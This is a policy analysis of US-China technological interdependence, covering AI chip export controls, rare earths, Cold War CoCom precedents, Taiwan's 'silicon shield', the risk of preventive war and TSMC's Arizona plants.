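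From December 2025 to May 2026 the department approved exports of 879,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to figures released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that 272,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. These approvals are hard to defend for anyone who believes that Beijing can commandeer a private company's computers.

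In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries of the H200 chips as negligible and noted that both governments were scrutinising them. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Washington has little leverage in threatening to withhold chips that China is not receiving.

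Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which the older rules on physical exports did not clearly cover. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in November, and suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out at roughly 760 H200s.

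The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule gives Washington information about users as well as the power to deny access, much as SWIFT did.

The same ABC News report contains a sign that China's leverage works too. Critics had faulted the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

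### Who could hold out longer?

Keohane and Nye returned to unequal dependence in their last joint essay, *The End of the Long American Century* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). They argue that a trade deficit can strengthen a country's bargaining position, because it has more imports to tax than its partner does. China sells the United States about three times as much as it buys, so on trade alone China appeared to be the weakest of America's main partners.

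But a trade balance does not measure vulnerability, as their own book showed by comparing oil with perfume. Rare earths are a tiny part of US-China trade, yet they gave Beijing some of its strongest leverage. The 2025 essay does list rare minerals among China's means of retaliation, and it predicts that the trade war will shift as each side learns where the other is vulnerable. The controls of October 2025 fit that prediction.

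The United States is more sensitive than China to a sudden cut-off. Manufacturers use up magnets continuously, and a shortage led Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025, less than two months after China began requiring licences for magnet exports. Chips last for years, so if China lost access to new American processors, the ones it already has would keep working, but its computing power would grow more slowly.

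China's vulnerability depends on how soon it can produce enough good chips itself. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites does not measure the national gap, but Huawei's low output limits what it can supply anywhere in China.

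Chinese developers have made more progress in running AI models on domestic chips than in training models on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' requests is easier for a new chip than training a leading model, which needs thousands of processors to work closely together for weeks. China has therefore replaced American chips for some uses but has not been able to replace them in quantity.

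China will probably need years to make up its shortfall in chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, a type that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, and mass production would take longer.

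Replacing Chinese rare earths requires less new science but a lot of building. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in the autumn of 2025 that China's leverage would last no more than 12 to 24 months. More than a year later, China still refines over 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift. A large American magnet factory with Pentagon backing should start up in 2028. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China interrupted shipments in 2010, but more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent.

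Each side would therefore need several years to replace what it buys from the other. China probably faces the harder technical problem, which favours Washington in a long contest. But a cut-off of rare earths would close American factories long before a chip embargo hurt China as much, and an elected government may make concessions before it benefits from its longer-term advantage.

### What CoCom achieved

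If the American advantage lies in the long run, Washington and its allies have to keep the controls working for years. They tried this during the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom, 1949–1994), in which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on technologies to deny the Soviet bloc. Pottinger wants a similar arrangement centred on restricting chipmaking.

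CoCom appears to have delayed Soviet progress in electronics. In 1978, the Pentagon official who ran the American effort estimated that the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on CoCom's lessons for controls on China. Pottinger likewise says that export controls tend to delay a rival's access to a technology more than prevent it. A few years' delay could matter more in AI than it did in Soviet electronics if AI soon changes the military balance, but a government that expected such a change would also have more reason to fear being cut off.

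CoCom's list of forbidden goods grew, partly because American officials moved from restricting products to restricting the knowledge needed to make them. The chip controls have expanded similarly, from processors and equipment in 2022 to include memory in 2024 and rented computing in 2026. Pottinger's proposals for older chips would widen them again. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that wider controls are harder to enforce and give suppliers more reason to stop cooperating.

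The Soviet Union also obtained much Western technology despite the controls, through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold it machinery that helped make its submarines quieter. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of what it acquired. Chinese companies can, and Huawei recovered from sanctions that commentators had called lethal. The same few years of delay may therefore be harder to achieve this time.

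The other difficulty is getting allies to cooperate. CoCom caused bitter disputes even though allies had more reason to fear the Soviet Union than many of them have to fear China, and far less trade to lose. Some members of Congress now want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Keohane and Nye warn in their 2025 essay that partners who come to see the United States as an unreliable bully will be slow to cooperate and will reduce their dependence on it where they can. For Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, that could mean designing American parts out of their machines, which would weaken Washington's legal power to restrict what they sell to China.

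## Whether dependence on Taiwan's chips deters war

Export controls may also affect how much China would lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. The journalist Craig Addison argued in a 2001 book that those factories form a "silicon shield" around the island. In Asia Times's summary of the theory, China will not attack because its economy needs Taiwanese chips, and other countries will oppose an attack because they need them too. Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's chips and has around 90 percent of the capacity for the most advanced processors, according to *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026).

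Other writers think the factories put Taiwan in danger. Some fear that China will invade to seize them. Others argue that American export controls have weakened China's restraint, because a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less if the factories are destroyed. These claims need separate tests, because China might be unable to run captured factories and still have good reason not to destroy them.

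### What holds Beijing back

Christensen finds evidence of restraint in Beijing's sanctions on Taiwan. The island depends on the mainland's economy far more than the mainland depends on the island's, and Beijing has been hostile to Taiwan's government since 2016. Yet its sanctions have mostly hit goods such as fruit and soft drinks. Beijing has largely spared electronics and telecommunications products, which make up about 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the mainland and which mainland factories build into their own goods. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the asymmetry favours Beijing, but Beijing can't exploit it without hurting its own manufacturers.

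This is good evidence about sanctions but weaker evidence about war. Beijing gives up little by punishing fruit growers to show displeasure, but in a war it would be fighting for the island itself. Christensen also credits economic ties with helping to prevent serious fighting in the Taiwan Strait since 1958. Chips cannot explain the first three decades of that peace, because TSMC was founded only in 1987.

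China would lose far more in a war than its supply of chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives the losses for individual countries.

| Economy | Estimated loss of output in the first year of war |
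|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 percent |
| South Korea | 23 percent |
| China | 11 percent |
| World | 9.6 percent |
| United States | 6.6 percent |

A Bloomberg report that June put the global loss somewhat lower, at more than 8 percent, and the European Union's loss at about $2 trillion. Germany would suffer most in the EU because its manufacturers need both Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, said in September that the cost could exceed that of the Second World War (Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026)).

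Sceptics reply that Beijing wants Taiwan whatever the consequences. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao points out in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) that Chinese leaders saw unification as part of the country's "great rejuvenation" long before the AI boom, and that Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification. An earlier Council article argues that Beijing would be just as determined if Taiwan were a poor farming society, and that leaders who chose war would already have accepted the economic damage.

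But a government can want a territory for decades for political reasons and still keep putting off an attempt to take it because the losses would be too great. A separate Council on Foreign Relations analysis of China's reliance on Taiwanese chips takes roughly this position. It describes the reliance as discouraging the use of force but probably not enough to prevent it, since Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible.

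Dependence on Taiwan's chips is least likely to deter war if Beijing concludes that it is about to lose Taiwan for good. In a paper on Taiwan's chips from about the time of the October 2022 export controls, Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, predicted that China would accept enormous economic costs if force looked like the only remaining route to unification.

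### Could China use captured factories?

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from "two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". In 2022, a Chinese economist proposed seizing TSMC.

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that a captured chip factory, unlike a captured oil well, is useless without its foreign suppliers. Those suppliers also depend on one another, since the Dutch lithography machines contain German lasers and optics. Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. They accept that TSMC would be a tempting target if it could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone.

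ASML can reportedly also disable its most advanced machines remotely. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, writes that the Dutch government tested this "kill switch" in simulated invasions. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Defense Priorities adds that an occupier would struggle to keep the engineers who know how to run the plants.

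Pham and Scholten draw on an academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which covers all international crises and examines which of them escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether certain conditions are present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. A researcher might, for example, compare crises between countries that trade raw materials with crises between countries that make products together. The study found that shared production generally favours peace, and that what countries traded mattered more than how much. A separate case study applies the argument to chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

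The study covers only crises that occurred, so it cannot measure how often shared production prevents them. Benjamin Fordham found a similar gap in Copeland's cases. Countries that make products together also tend to have other reasons to avoid war, and few past crises involved anything as hard to replace as ASML's machines.

Pham and Scholten give a convincing reason not to invade Taiwan to seize its chip factories. Their case against invading at all is weaker, because a government that wants the island for political reasons may not care whether the factories run afterwards. It would care more about losing the foreign machines, parts and software that its own chip industry needs, and Pham and Scholten also count on that fear to deter an invasion.

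The same reasoning applies to American proposals to destroy the factories during an invasion. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in the first Trump administration, compared the idea to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940 to keep it from Germany. The Council on Foreign Relations article opposing such plans argues that they would not deter Beijing. If China isn't invading to get TSMC, the threat of destroying its factories won't stop the invasion.

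### Would Washington fight for the chips?

American dependence on Taiwan has grown with the AI boom. Hsiao reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip. She concludes that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Benard and Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute before a 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, called the island "the center of the world's most important tech stack" and objected to treating it as something to trade away.

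The United States protected Taiwan long before it needed the island's chips, and its commitment doesn't depend on them. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that the United States has wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of Taiwan since 1945 because of the island's location, and would do so even if TSMC did not exist. This overstates how steady American policy was. In January 1950 President Harry Truman ruled out military aid to the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, and he sent the navy to the strait only after North Korea invaded South Korea that June.

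It is harder to say whether chips strengthen that commitment. A war to save the factories could easily destroy them, so dependence gives Washington a stronger reason to prevent a war than to join one that has started. Defense Priorities argues that a war between the United States and China would do far more damage than any loss of chips. If Beijing expects Washington to reason this way, American dependence will do little to deter an attack.

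Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that the chip trade could instead draw the United States into a war it ought to avoid. China has nuclear weapons, cares intensely about Taiwan and would be fighting close to home, while most Americans have only secondary interests at stake. He therefore rejects protecting TSMC's factories as a reason to intervene. He also suspects that TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like "a large bribe" for American protection.

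Goldstein mainly argues about what the United States should do. His worry that Taiwan's chips could draw the country into a war makes sense only if the silicon shield has some influence on its leaders.

### Have export controls weakened the restraint?

When Washington barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, warned that cutting China off would reduce TSMC's value as a deterrent. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he argued that this had happened. In his view, Chinese companies were learning to manage with chips made at home, while the American AI industry had become completely dependent on Taiwan.

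Thompson would let Huawei and other Chinese companies order chips from TSMC again and buy Nvidia's best processors. He would also tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese foundries could not replace TSMC. Pottinger wants to restrict equipment for a similar reason, but Thompson would also give China access to the most advanced chips. He admits this would "unleash China in terms of AI" and calls some of his own proposals distasteful or even dangerous.

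Pham and Scholten likewise argue that controls push China to replace foreign suppliers and so reduce what it would lose in a war. They would keep narrow controls on technology with direct military uses and give them expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. This would turn what Christensen calls economic warfare into something closer to a conditional threat.

US export controls have probably weakened China's incentive to avoid war, but not by much so far. China gets about a third of its chips from Taiwan, according to Asia Times, and it can still buy most kinds. More than three years after the October 2022 controls, Bloomberg estimated that war would still reduce China's output by 11 percent.

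The controls have had a larger effect on relative losses in AI. Pham and Scholten cite figures that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at about 15 percent. American companies also plan to buy far more of TSMC's future output. Destroying the foundries would therefore slow American AI much more than Chinese AI, which matters to a government that cares about its position relative to its rival.

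Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling the chips to China, and at Davos in January 2026 he compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson replied in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it depends on factories that Chinese missiles can reach. He fears that China might attack Taiwan if it can't get the chips, while Amodei fears how China could use them.

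A practical objection to Thompson's remedy is that Beijing may refuse to become dependent again. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao cites this as evidence that Beijing isn't planning to take Taiwan for its factories. Washington can allow Chinese companies to use TSMC but cannot make Beijing agree. If Beijing adopts the rule, China will lose less from a war even if Washington lifts every control.

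Selling finished processors would also create less dependence than Thompson wants, because chips last for years and Beijing could stockpile them before attacking. Regular orders placed with TSMC would tie China more closely to Taiwan, but the proposed Chinese rule would forbid them.

The choice depends partly on when war is most likely. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their case assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who thinks the danger is greatest in the next few years might prefer to keep the controls and the technological lead they protect.

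### Attacking before the gap widens

The controls could also give China a reason to attack sooner. Thompson argues that Beijing has been patient partly because its military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States were about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI while China could not get the chips to keep up, waiting would become dangerous for China. It could then fire missiles at TSMC's factories without invading Taiwan. This is the logic of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Copeland's theory follows the same logic, except that the expected decline comes from losing trade.

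In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that by taking Taiwan, Beijing could achieve unification and cut off most of America's AI chips at the same time. It would gain most by acting before factories elsewhere could replace Taiwan's. They note that Xi has ordered the armed forces to be able to invade by 2027, about when some technology executives expect AI to match human abilities. But the order doesn't mean he has decided to attack, and they say that politics will matter more to Beijing than AI. They also mention China's weak economy and doubts about its army as reasons for caution.

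AI would give Chinese leaders a reason to strike only if they believed that AI would decide the balance of power, that China could not catch up in other ways, and that an attack would slow the United States in time.

It is unclear whether they believe the first. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes of CNAS examines Chinese policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength.

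China also has some reason to think it can keep up. Hsiao describes an American lead of months, which seemed to shrink in 2026 with models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. An attack on Taiwan would slow the growth of American computing power but would not remove the existing lead, so it might come too late if Chinese leaders waited until that lead looked decisive.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three ways the race for AGI could lead to preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a country would be more likely to start such a war to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. On that view, if the United States developed AGI first, an American attack on Chinese AI would be more likely than a Chinese attack on Taiwan's factories. CNAS recommends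 that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

### What the Arizona factories change

TSMC opened an advanced factory in Arizona in late 2024 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in 2025, including some for Nvidia. In early 2026 those chips still had to go to Taiwan for testing and for packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, as Thompson noted in *TSMC Risk*. TSMC also keeps its research and its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan, partly because the Taiwanese government requires it.

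Much more investment is on the way. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Goldstein cites a plan for TSMC to build ten plants in the United States for about $250 billion.

The factories will take years to have much effect. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a new plant takes two to three years to build. He expected TSMC's worldwide investment of $52–56 billion in 2026 to add almost nothing to output that year, only a little in 2027, and much more in 2028 and 2029. Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the time he leaves office in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the plants will make a real difference before the AI race reaches a decisive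 stage, because Arizona is short of workers and water. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

Analysts disagree about how the Arizona plants will affect the American commitment to Taiwan. Pham and Scholten expect the United States to become less willing to defend the island once it can make enough chips at home. Goldstein fears that TSMC's presence will make it more willing, and the Stimson Center also thinks closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies could reinforce the shield. Both effects are plausible at different times. As long as the plants need Taiwan for packaging and research, a war would disrupt them, and each new plant adds to what the United States could lose. Once they can operate independently, the United States will have less reason to fight for the factories in Taiwan.

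Attacking Taiwan's factories would do less to slow American AI if the United States had independent plants. China's incentive to attack, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe it, is therefore strongest before those plants are ready. China may also need Taiwan and its foreign suppliers less by then, if its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is working.
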